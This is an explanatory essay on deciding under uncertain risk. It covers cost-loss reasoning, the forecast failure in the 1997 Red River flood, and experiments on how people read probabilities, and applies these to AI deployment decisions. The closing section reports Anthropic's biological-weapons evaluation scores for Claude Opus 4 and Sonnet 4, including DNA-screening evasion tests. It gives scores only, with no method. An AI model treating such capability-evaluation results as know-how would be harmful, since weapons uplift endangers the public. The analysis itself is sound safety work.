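All these calculations need a probability, and weather forecasters can show that theirs are reliable. Wilks cites a check of about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half a year in 1980. That is enough cases to check whether it rained on about 30% of the occasions when the forecast was 30%. Richardson points out that if it rained on 40% of them, forecasters can relabel those forecasts as 40%.

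Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes. A run of 50 releases without a catastrophe would have a 61% chance of occurring if each release carried a 1% risk, and a 36% chance if each carried a 2% risk. Such a record hardly helps to distinguish the two risks, although a decider with a cost-loss ratio of 1.5% should take the precaution if the risk is 2% but not if it is 1%.

Larger tests of the same kind do not solve this. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use surveys to illustrate the general problem. Recruiting more people at the same response rate reveals nothing about those who do not respond. Only a different kind of data or a further assumption can help, and stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Similarly, more biology exam questions cannot settle whether a novice could make a weapon, but a laboratory trial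 with novices would supply a different kind of data.

People also dispute C and L. Palmer and Richardson accept that a loss can include human suffering, but the model still needs a number for it. Richardson's method avoids putting a price on lives. The decider compares the certain cost of the precaution with a gamble between the best outcome (no precaution and no harm) and the worst (no precaution and the full loss). The decider's threshold is the probability of the worst outcome at which the two options seem equally good. Risk-averse people will name a threshold lower than C/L. However, this method captures only the decider's preferences, and the people who would suffer the loss might have different ones.

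### Deciders who reject expected loss

Some decision-makers don't accept the averaging when they don't know the probabilities. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn they know is half black and half white than on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn can explain the preference in both cases. Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational, and others that expected loss is the wrong rule for such cases.

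Dominitz and Manski find near-universal agreement that a decision-maker should discard an action if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. There is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions. One option is maximin, which means picking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available in the circumstances, and the decision-maker picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

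If the decider knows nothing about the probability, maximin favours every precaution that costs less than the loss, even against a one-in-a-billion danger. Under minimax regret, the decider compares the regret of a needless precaution, C, with the regret of an unprotected loss, L − C, and acts when C is less than half of L. These answers are crude because they use no evidence about p. A range for p makes both rules more discriminating. If the ends of the earlier range, 0.002 to 0.2 attacks a year, are firm bounds, a decider who minimises expected loss should pay up to about 0.04L a year to prevent the attacks, given the bell curve assumed earlier. The limit rises to the midpoint of the range, 0.101L, under minimax regret, and to the top, 0.2L, under maximin.

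The main disagreement is over whether to assume a curve at all. Dominitz and Manski argue that analysts often have little credible basis for choosing one, and they call conclusions that rest on such assumptions "incredible certitude". The 0.04L figure depends heavily on the bell curve, which no evidence supports. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, takes the opposite side. According to Cooke, the economist Frank Knight, to whom the idea of "deep uncertainty" is often traced, simply meant subjective probability and expected scientists to quantify it. Cooke objects that people now frequently use the term to block quantification. A decider who refuses to state a probability still has to release the model or hold it back, and either choice implies some view of the odds.

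### Checking whether the dispute affects the action

The parties often don't need to settle these arguments, because every reasonable position leads to the same action. They can check this by calculating the best action across a range of cost-loss ratios and probabilities. Weather researchers already do this for ratios. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI ensemble forecaster, reports the forecaster's value over a range of ratios because users differ so much. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau lets a decision-maker state lower and upper probabilities and uses them to test how sensitive a decision is.

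In this example, estimates again range from 0.002 to 0.2 attacks a year, and estimates of the loss from one attack range from $50 billion to $100 billion. A filter that would stop the attacks costs between $10 million and $50 million a year, so its cost-loss ratio is between 0.01% and 0.1%. Even the highest ratio is below the lowest estimate of the yearly probability of an attack, which is 0.2%. The filter is therefore worth buying under all three rules and at every point in the ranges, and decision-makers can choose it without agreeing on the probability or waiting for another test.

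This check is reliable only if its ranges are. If the lower end of the range for attacks reflects only sampling error in a test score, the rules may only appear to agree. The check can also show that the dispute matters. Suppose the alternative to the filter is a year's delay costing $2 billion to $5 billion, which puts the ratio between 2% and 10%. At 2%, all three rules favour the delay. At 10%, minimax regret and maximin still favour it, but minimising expected loss means rejecting it. The parties could then look for the facts that would settle the matter and are easiest to establish. If they could establish that the delay would cost no more than $3 billion and that one attack would cost $100 billion, the ratio would be at most 3%, and all three rules would favour the delay.

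## A single number that misled: the Red River flood of 1997

In the spring of 1997 the US National Weather Service expected the Red River to crest at about 49 feet between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The two cities prepared for 52 feet. The river broke through their levees on 18 April and crested four days later at 54.35 feet. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), fewer than 20 of the area's 5,000 homes escaped damage. The National Weather Service's *Event Overview* estimates the damage at $3.6 billion in and around the two cities. The U.S. Geological Survey's *1997 Floods in the Red River of the North and Missouri River* gives a lower total of nearly $2 billion for a wider region.

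### How the forecast stayed at 49 feet

On 27 February the Weather Service published two possible crests, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if precipitation was normal. It gave no figure for a wet spring and no numerical measure of uncertainty. City officials added a 3-foot buffer to the 49 feet.

A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then brought one to three inches of precipitation. It also disrupted data collection, and forecasters did not have new estimates of the snow until 13 April. According to the National Weather Service timeline, the daily bulletins gave 49 feet throughout, but from 6 April they dropped the condition "with normal precipitation" because more than the normal amount had already fallen.

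The forecast rose to 50 feet on 14 April, to as much as 52 feet on the evening of 17 April, and to 53 and then 54 feet on 18 April. The levees failed that day, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet.

Most of this late rise came from converting the river's flow into a height, not from a higher estimate of the flow. Forecasters make this conversion with a rating curve, which they build from past measurements. The highest flow ever measured at Grand Forks was 82,000 cubic feet per second, in 1979. On 14 April the forecasters expected 110,000, so their software had to extend the curve beyond the data. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* traces about 3.8 feet of error to the conversion and related effects. The river's very gentle slope accounted for 2 feet, bridges for 0.8 and an early peak in the flow that the model missed for 0.4, which left 0.6 unexplained.

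### What readers took the number to mean

The Weather Service's review found that the crest had equalled or exceeded the outlook's higher figure, 49 feet, in 6 of 12 years, including 1997. That made 49 feet roughly a median, so the outlook's two figures were not the ends of a range.

Few people read it that way. *Who decides?* (1999), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., examined the division of responsibility in the flood. *El Niño Policy Issues*, part of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his analysis of interviews with local decision-makers in May 1997. Some had expected a crest between 47.5 and 49 feet. Others took 49 feet as a maximum, as did the *Grand Forks Herald*, which reported a "maximum 49-foot crest" on 8 April. A third group expected exactly 49 feet. Among those who allowed for error, estimates of its size ranged from 1 to 6 feet.

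Earlier floods made the 49-foot forecast look more certain than it was. In 1979 the Weather Service had also forecast 49 feet, and the river reached 48.8, a record for the century. The cities survived that flood and fought off another in 1996 without damage. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* concludes that a forecast only 0.2 feet above the record created complacency, and that repeating the number made it seem certain.

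A warning in words had a different effect. At a press conference on 18 March, the Weather Service predicted "more water than you've ever seen before", and sales of flood insurance rose sharply. The National Research Council takes the rise in sales as evidence that the public understood the danger. The rise is weak evidence that words work better than numbers, because the press conference also made the national news and because a household can buy insurance far more easily than a city can raise its levees.

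### The chance of overtopping

The Weather Service had the means to estimate its own error. This table gives its mid-March outlooks for East Grand Forks, assuming normal precipitation, and the crests that followed:

| Year | Outlook (feet) | Crest (feet) | Crest minus outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1982 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
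| 1986 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
| 1996 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |

The average miss, in either direction, was 3.2 feet, or about 8% of the outlook. The National Research Council gives a rounder figure of 10%.

We can turn this record into a probability if we assume that the 1997 error came from the same distribution as the earlier ones, that errors in different years were independent, and that they did not grow with the height of the river. We also assume that the levees would hold up to 52 feet and fail above that. The cities would then flood if the crest was more than 3 feet above the outlook. The crest had exceeded the outlook by that much once in 11 years, in 1989, which suggests a 9% chance of flooding.

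One flood in 11 years is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval around that 9% runs from 0.2% to 41%. Other reasonable methods give higher estimates. If errors grow in proportion to the outlook, the 1984 error scales up to 2.99 feet, almost enough to raise the count to two years in 11, or 18%. A bell curve centred on the outlook, with its spread set by the root-mean-square of past errors (4.5 feet), gives 25%. That is probably too high, because the two largest errors were both overestimates and a symmetrical curve treats underestimates of that size as equally likely. If past outlooks really tended to run too high, correcting the bell curve for their average overestimate of 1.7 feet gives 14%.

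In March, a fair estimate of the chance of overtopping was therefore between about one in ten and one in four, and it should have been higher after the blizzard. The height of the levees was also uncertain. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) quotes a local recollection that "we were protected to 49 feet" before the forecasts began to climb. If that was the true height in March, the chance of overtopping was about even.

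### Was more protection worth the cost?

Suppose the cities could have built to 55 feet instead of 52 for an extra $80 million. That is a deliberately high guess, given that the Army Corps of Engineers used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early flood-fighting. Assume also that any overtopping would cause the full $3.6 billion of damage, although nobody knew that figure in advance. The cost-loss ratio is then 2.2%, well below even the lowest estimate of 9%, so the extra height would have been worth paying for.

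The conclusion survives harsher assumptions, though only just. If the loss was $1.8 billion, in line with the Geological Survey's lower total, and hurriedly raised levees would have prevented only half of it, the ratio is

80 / (0.5 × 1,800) = 8.9%.

That is almost exactly the 1-in-11 estimate, so a decider who held all of these pessimistic views could reasonably have been undecided.

The case for insurance was much clearer. InsuranceNewsNet's *2020 flood insurance changes to have little impact on GF, EGF cities* gives a typical premium of about $460 a year in Grand Forks. If that is a rough guide to 1997, and a breach would flood almost every home, as it did, then at a 9% chance of a breach a policy was worth buying if a flood would do more than about $5,000 of insured damage. Even if the 1997 premium was five times as high, the threshold would have been only about $25,000. Insurance would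 have covered most of the household's bill.

Insurance Journal (2011) reports that a flood insurance policy must be in effect for 30 days before it covers flood damage. If the same rule applied in 1997, someone who bought a policy on the day of the press conference would have been covered from 17 April, one day before the levees failed, and anyone who waited for the forecast to rise above 49 feet would have been about four weeks too late.

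### Error bars, local choices or lack of time?

The National Research Council puts much of the blame on missing uncertainty information. The river models could not produce probabilities, but forecasters could have estimated the uncertainty from the record above. Welles, Sorooshian and colleagues found that few hydrologists at the time had paid any attention to verifying river forecasts.

A range alone might not have saved the cities. Adding the largest earlier underestimate, 4.3 feet, to the outlook gives 53.3 feet, and a levee built to that height would still have been a foot too low. The past errors came from years when the river stayed within or close to the measured part of the rating curve. In 1997 the flow went far beyond it, so those errors were a poor guide to how far off the outlook could be. The Corps had a more accurate curve for Grand Forks, drafted for a design study, but did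 not pass it on because it had no reason at the time to think the draft was better.

Local officials also wanted a single number, chose the 3-foot buffer themselves, and tried to protect every neighbourhood, whereas Fargo, upstream, sacrificed certain streets to save the rest. Pielke concluded that communities should decide how much risk to accept, and that local officials should rely less on forecasts. But the comparison with Fargo is imperfect, because its crest was only about 2 feet above its outlook, and a 3-foot buffer would have covered an error of that size in Grand Forks too.

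Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, faults both forecasters and officials for "probability-thinking", meaning that they planned for what seemed most likely and neglected the worst case. The criticism is sound, but the label is unfortunate, because planning for the most likely crest ignores the probabilities of all the others. A decision-maker who had weighed a 10% chance of losing the city would have given the worst case serious thought.

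By the middle of April the blizzard and the cold had also made sandbagging extremely difficult. The Corps did not tell its crews to raise the levees to 54 feet until 16 April, two days before the levees failed. It later argued that neither federal agency could have given an earlier warning. On the morning of 18 April water was already seeping in behind the levees, and even a finished 54-foot levee would have been slightly too low.

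That argument applies to a warning that the forecast was wrong, but not to a warning that it *might* be wrong by several feet, which was possible in February, 50 days before the breach. The missing error bars are therefore the most important of the three explanations, although mainly for precautions other than the levees. According to the Weather Service's review, the stepwise forecasts led crews to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. An early statement that 54 feet was possible would have given the cities a reason to plan a second line of defence, and households a reason to buy insurance while it could still help them. The experiments in the next section test whether people act on such statements.

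### Flood forecasts since 1997

The review's survey team asked users what they would prefer and got conflicting answers. Some wanted one best estimate. Others wanted a range, but only if it was narrow, or said they would use only its top value. Some asked for several crest levels with the chance of exceeding each.

The Weather Service moved towards the last of these. According to its report *Actions Taken Following the Red River of the North Flood of 1997* (1998), by August 1998 it had added explanations of uncertainty to its products and had made the Red River its first priority for a new probabilistic system, which uses 40 years of precipitation data to calculate the probability of different crests. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported that the March 2009 outlook for Fargo gave a 50% chance of the river reaching 38.6 feet. The 49 feet forecast in 1997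 had been much the same kind of number, but the Weather Service had issued it without a probability.

Not every forecast changed. Hoss (2013) found in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* that emergency managers still received daily forecasts as single water levels for the next four days. These could be wrong by several feet and tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times.

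### From a levee to a pass mark

An evaluator who reports that a model scored just below a capability threshold is like a forecaster who predicts 49 feet to a city with 52-foot levees. How reassuring the prediction or score is depends on how the margin compares with the typical error. In Grand Forks, the margin was 3 feet and the typical error was 4.5 feet. Repeating a score in a system card, a press release and a risk report can also mislead, because it is still one measurement.

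Like the forecasters who extended the rating curve, a developer that tests its most capable model yet is working beyond the range in which anyone has compared test results with real use. Errors from weaker models may be a poor guide to the errors for the new one, as the floods of the 1980s were in 1997.

Flood forecasters could build a record of their errors because the river's crest was measured within weeks of each spring outlook. Evaluators cannot build one this way, because releasing a model yields no such measurement of its danger. A company also chooses its threshold, whereas a levee has a physical height, and serious harm may begin well below the chosen threshold.

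Evaluators could still record one kind of error, namely how far their first estimate of a model's ability moved once someone tested it with better tools. GPT-4 Turbo's improved score on software flaws would be one entry. A dozen entries would be about as much evidence as the Weather Service had for East Grand Forks, and would help the people deciding on deployment judge how large a buffer to leave below a threshold. The record would not help them estimate how much harm a given ability would lead to.

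## Experiments on how people decide with uncertain forecasts

We can't know whether Grand Forks would have acted in the spring of 1997 on a warning that the river could reach 54 feet, but researchers can give similar people the same forecast in different forms and compare what they do. The most informative experiments set in advance the cost of a precaution, the loss it would prevent and the probability of that loss, so that the cost-loss rule gives a right answer for every choice.

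### Salting a road in winter

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, asked students to play the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each simulated night, the student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The cost-loss ratio was therefore one-sixth, so the best choice was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

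The researchers analysed answers from 284 of the 304 students who took part, after dropping those whose answers looked careless. Each student played 120 nights and could win a few dollars. One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of days out of 100. The last group saw the temperature with advice on whether to salt, which a computer calculated from the cost-loss ratio. On half of the nights, the forecast errors were twice as large.

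The table gives results for the 150 or so students who had the more accurate forecasts first. "Avoidable expense" is the amount per night above what the best possible strategy would cost. The researchers calculated it from the probabilities, so luck with the weather doesn't affect it.

| Forecast | Avoidable expense | Failed to salt at a 17–23% chance | Salted needlessly at a 10–16% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
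| Temperature only | $330 | 51% | 30% |
| With advice | $293 | 51% | 22% |
| With a percentage | $223 | 65% | 10% |
| With days out of 100 | $205 | 54% | 21% |

Students who saw a percentage wasted about a third less than those who saw only a temperature. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for one extra clause in a forecast. The advice made no significant difference, although a student who always followed it would have had a perfect score. On average, students followed it for three nights and then stopped.

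The benefit of the probabilities depended on which set of forecasts students saw first. The format made no significant difference among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, perhaps because the early errors had already led them to distrust the forecasts.

No group did well in absolute terms, either. A student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have spent only about $38 a night more than one who followed the best strategy. The payment rule discouraged constant salting, because students won money only if they finished with more than it would have left them. That made gambling attractive, so the experiment may exaggerate people's appetite for risk.

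### When a small chance justifies a precaution

Seeing the percentage helped students avoid needless salting, but it also made them more likely not to salt when they should have. On nights with a 17–23% chance of freezing, those who saw it left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. People who haven't worked out the cost-loss ratio may think a 20% chance is too low to act on, and hardly any of the students had worked it out. When asked about strategy, only two of the 155 who had seen a probability mentioned weighing the cost against the penalty. Those who named a percentage as their cut-off put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the right figure. This is worrying for AI, where a precaution against a catastrophe can be worth taking even if the chance of it is 1% or less.

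The two psychologists found a larger effect when they added one extreme night to the game. Students could pay $2,000 for a special treatment that protected against a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 0°F or below, so the cut-off was again 17%. Some of the 286 students in the analysis saw the chance of such a night as a percentage. Others saw how the odds compared with a typical winter night, for example "13.5 times greater". The table shows how many bought the treatment.

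| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With a percentage | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Each cell has only about 24 students, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the gap in the bottom row is far too wide to be due to chance. Most students acted when they saw only a forecast of 2°F, but most did not when they were also shown a 31% chance of disaster.

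Relative odds had the opposite problem. They led 41% of students to buy the treatment at a 10% chance, when it wasn't worth the money. An evaluator who reports that a model makes an attack "five times as likely" could cause the same problem, because the phrase is equally alarming whether the starting chance is one in ten or one in a million.

Tornado warnings have a similar weakness at low probabilities. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) reviews two studies that compared maps coloured by probability with an ordinary warning area. The coloured maps led to more protective choices when the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%, but made little difference at lower probabilities.

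One remedy is to put a recommendation beside the probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with 240 students, who each played 100 rounds of a simple cost-loss game. A loss cost 100 tokens and its probability varied from round to round, averaging 50%. For half of the students the precaution cost 25 tokens, which makes it the sensible default. Their results were:

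| Information each round | Took the precaution when it was worthwhile | Declined it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 28% |
| Probability | 78% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 87% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 91% |

The recommendation was better at keeping people to the default, and the probability was better at moving them away from it. Students who had both did almost as well on each count as those who had whichever single format was better. When the precaution cost 75 tokens, going without it became the default, so probabilities were now better at getting people to take the precaution.

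In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how the cost, the loss and the probability produced the recommendation. The explanation was no substitute for showing the probability. Joslyn and LeClerc had found much the same in the salting game, where neither a mathematical nor a plain-language explanation of the advice reduced students' expenses.

### Warnings that people may ignore

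Students may have abandoned the salting advice because it so often seemed wrong. With a cut-off of 17%, even good advice leads to salting on many nights when there is no freeze. Psychologists call the resulting loss of trust the cry wolf effect. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model.

Suppose that a forecaster warns whenever the probability p of a loss L reaches a threshold t, and that a fraction q of people respond to a warning by taking a precaution that costs C. The expected expense after a warning is

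qC + (1 − q)pL,

and without a warning it is pL. If q never changes, the best threshold is still the cost-loss ratio. Roulston and Smith instead let compliance fall as false alarms become more common. Their simplest version assumes that q equals t, so that a forecaster who warns at 10% persuades 10% of people and one who warns at 60% persuades 60%. It also assumes that the forecasts are reliable and that all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. Writing c for C/L, the average expense as a share of L is then

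½ + ct(1 − t) − t(1 − t²)/2,

which is lowest when

t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3.

Take a precaution that costs $10 million and a loss of $100 million. The cost-loss ratio is 10%, but the formula gives a best threshold of 59%:

| | Warn at 10% | Warn at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that are false alarms | 45% | 21% |
| Share of people who comply | 10% | 59% |
| Average expense per occasion | $46 million | $33 million |

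The higher threshold gives people no warning when the chance of a loss is 50%, but it saves $13 million because far more of them heed the warnings they get. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

However, if everyone complied with warnings at 10%, the average expense would be only $9.5 million. Getting people to comply would therefore save much more than raising the threshold to account for their noncompliance. A higher threshold also saves less when events are rare. In a more general version of the model, the saving falls below 5% if high probabilities seldom occur and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because hardly any forecast is then certain enough to make them act.

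LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the idea in the salting game. They changed the penalty to $5,000, which made 20% the right cut-off for salting, and had the computer advise salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Depending on the threshold, 53% to 68% of its warnings were false alarms. The analysis included 354 of the 388 students who took part.

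Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve compliance, trust or decisions. Showing the probability beside the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, it cut the average expense from $1,050 to $991 a night, where the lowest possible was $920. It also raised compliance. Students complied least with advice at the 40% threshold, although the simple model predicts the most compliance there, perhaps because they noticed freezes that came without a warning.

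People who can check a warning themselves may not need protection from false alarms. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, examined radar records around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The high rate of false alerts did not appear to make controllers ignore true ones, and controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Because the data came from normal work, other differences between the facilities could have hidden a small effect.

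An AI evaluator should therefore be slow to raise a warning threshold to gain credibility. If a company's policy already requires safeguards above the threshold, raising it reduces protection without improving compliance. If the evaluator only advises, Roulston and Smith give another reason to report the probability itself. A forecaster who issues only warnings has to guess users' tolerance for false alarms as well as their costs.

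### Intervals that readers take for something else

A range can help only if readers understand what it covers. In an experiment, Joslyn and Savelli gave people a forecast of the day's high and the night's low, each with a bracket showing the range it had an 80% chance of falling within. A prominent key explained every number. Even so, 36% of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low, reading it as a definite forecast of how the temperature would change over the day. Some made worse decisions about heat and frost warnings as a result.

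The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends, a key inside the graphic and a plain "plus or minus" figure, but people kept making the mistake. When they removed the graphic and gave the same range in words and numbers, 94% of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

The range still helped many readers. People who weren't given one expected the temperature to vary more than it would, and made worse decisions about frost warnings. On average, people decided equally well with the bracket and with the text, so the reason to prefer text is that it helps a minority avoid gross errors. At a 36% error rate, about two members of a six-person committee would misunderstand the forecast.

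Readers can also confuse two kinds of error bars used in science. A confidence interval for an average shows how precisely researchers know it, while a prediction interval, which can be far wider, shows where individual results will fall. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, measured the effect of showing readers only one of these intervals.

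Their participants imagined competing in a game of sliding boulders over ice, with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" for the longer slide. A standard boulder slid 100 metres on average. A special one, which players could rent, averaged 104 metres. Single slides varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both boulders, so the special one would win only 57% of the time. But the averages came from 1,000 slides each, and their 95% confidence intervals reached only

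1.96 × 15.3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.95 metres

to either side. On a chart, the two intervals are far apart. The prediction intervals reach 30 metres to either side and overlap almost completely.

The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and analysed responses from the 1,743 who passed an attention check. People shown confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while people shown prediction intervals said 67%. This difference of 1.29 standard deviations is one of the largest format effects in this literature. The confidence interval group would also pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder and the prediction interval group 50, although its expected benefit was 17.5. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

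In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, keeping the confidence intervals but stretching the chart's axis to show the full spread of slides helped a little. Animations of single slides worked about as well as prediction intervals. The confidence intervals also made readers less sensitive to the true size of the effect. When the special boulder's chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, the average estimate rose by 3 percentage points among people who saw confidence intervals, compared with 10 among those who saw prediction intervals or animations.

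Leaving out the interval would not solve the problem. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (*Putting scientific results in perspective*, 2022) found that people overrate a treatment when they see only the difference between two averages, though adding confidence intervals can make this worse. Kale, Kay and Hullman (*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, 2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty display with and without a marker for the average, and found that adding the marker introduced only small biases.

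Which interval to report depends on the decision. Hofman and colleagues asked about a single contest, for which the spread of individual results matters most, but they note that a policymaker may care more about an average over many people. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI model may need to know both. If an uplift study finds that novices with the model score 4 points higher on average, the confidence interval shows how precisely the study estimated that average. It does not show whether everyone gained a little or a few people gained a lot, and a few highly capable people might be the greater danger.

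### Words, ranges and trust

Many experts avoid these problems by describing probabilities in words, but people interpret those words differently. Joslyn and Savelli cite experiments in which people gave "likely" a probability anywhere from 50% to 99%, and interpretations of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. A writer who uses "possible" to mean a remote chance of harm may therefore lead many readers to think harm is about as likely as not.

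David Budescu, a psychologist who took part in the work on "likely", later studied the fixed vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which each phrase stands for a stated range of probabilities. In samples from 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that readers understood the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the official meaning. Earlier work by Budescu with a similar result was one of Bolton and Katok's reasons for testing probabilities and recommendations together. A glossary at the back of a document is a weaker fix, since many people ignored even a key printed beside the temperature bracket.

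*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as officials sometimes fear. The five experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than as a numerical range.

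In the salting game, probabilities raised trust. On a five-point scale, students who saw only temperatures rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.1, while those who saw probabilities rated it at 2.6 or 2.8. This is compatible with the results of the trust experiments, where readers never found out whether the numbers were right. The students had seen the temperature forecasts miss repeatedly, and a probability made the misses easier to excuse.

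Trust in advice is a poor measure of whether the advice improves decisions. When LeClerc and Joslyn varied the warning threshold, students tended to put more trust in advice with fewer false alarms, even where it did not help them decide better.

### Professionals, committees and AI evaluations

Training does not prevent people from misreading uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli report that a third of the professional weather forecasters in one study thought deeper colours on a rainfall map meant heavier rain, when the colours showed how likely rain was. Almost half of the expert users in another study, including emergency managers and water planners, misread the part of a climate map that gave the chance of near-normal temperatures. Medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty also overestimated treatment effects in experiments that showed them only the uncertainty in an average.

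Experts may make better decisions with uncertain forecasts than non-experts. In an experiment on shipping routes, participants saw the uncertainty in sea-ice thickness either in one of several charts or as a plain probability. The format made no consistent difference to their decisions, but experts made more economically rational choices than non-experts and inferred more uncertainty from the same forecasts.

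As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that gives decision-makers the same AI evaluation result in different formats and compares their decisions. This section therefore has to rely on evidence from weather and games, some of which applies to AI evaluations better than the rest.

The misreadings probably carry over to deployment decisions, since they appear among professionals as well as students, and with temperatures as well as treatment effects. It is less clear that adding a probability would help as much. In the salting game, the researchers drew the temperatures from the stated probabilities, so the forecasts were reliable by design. An estimated probability of an AI catastrophe has no record of reliability, and a committee could reasonably give it less weight than the students gave theirs.

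Students also found out after every choice whether they had been right. A release committee makes far fewer decisions and may never learn whether a precaution prevented anything, so it has less chance to learn a sensible cut-off through practice. But it also sees fewer clear false alarms that might make it lose patience with warnings.

Higher stakes could make a deployment committee's decisions better or worse than the students'. A committee with months of revenue at risk has more reason than a student to study the evidence, and it can ask staff to work out the cost-loss ratio. It also has more reason to favour a reading that permits release. The students bore the full penalty for a bad choice, while a company might bear only part of the damage its model causes. None of the main experiments described here had people decide as a group, so they cannot show whether discussion corrects a misreading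 or spreads it.

Despite these differences, I would take the results on small probabilities most seriously, because the safeguard takes so little effort. A report that gives a 3% chance of harm can add that the proposed delay is worthwhile above 2%, and show the cost of delay and the loss from harm used to calculate that threshold. Readers who weigh these differently can then work out their own threshold, and those who would have dismissed 3% as negligible have a reason not to.

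A government institute could test such a report inexpensively by giving several groups of officials and company managers a file on a fictional model. The file would state the cost of a delay and the loss from an attack. Some groups would see a verdict of "below the threshold", some a score with its interval, and some a probability with the cut-off beside it. Because the researchers set the costs and the probability, they would know which groups decided correctly.

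## Acting because danger could not be ruled out: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, had not settled whether the model could help people make biological weapons. In May 2025, the company released it with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, and said it did not yet know whether they were necessary.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards if it reaches this threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below it, so an inconclusive test also leads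 to the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also had reasons for the decision besides the test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model even without an established need, partly to gain practice with them. The test results probably mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, which Anthropic judged to be below the threshold and released under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

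### The biological weapons tests

In the system card for the two models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, in which a high score shows that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests are of the first kind. These were the main results:

| Test | Benchmark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
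| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

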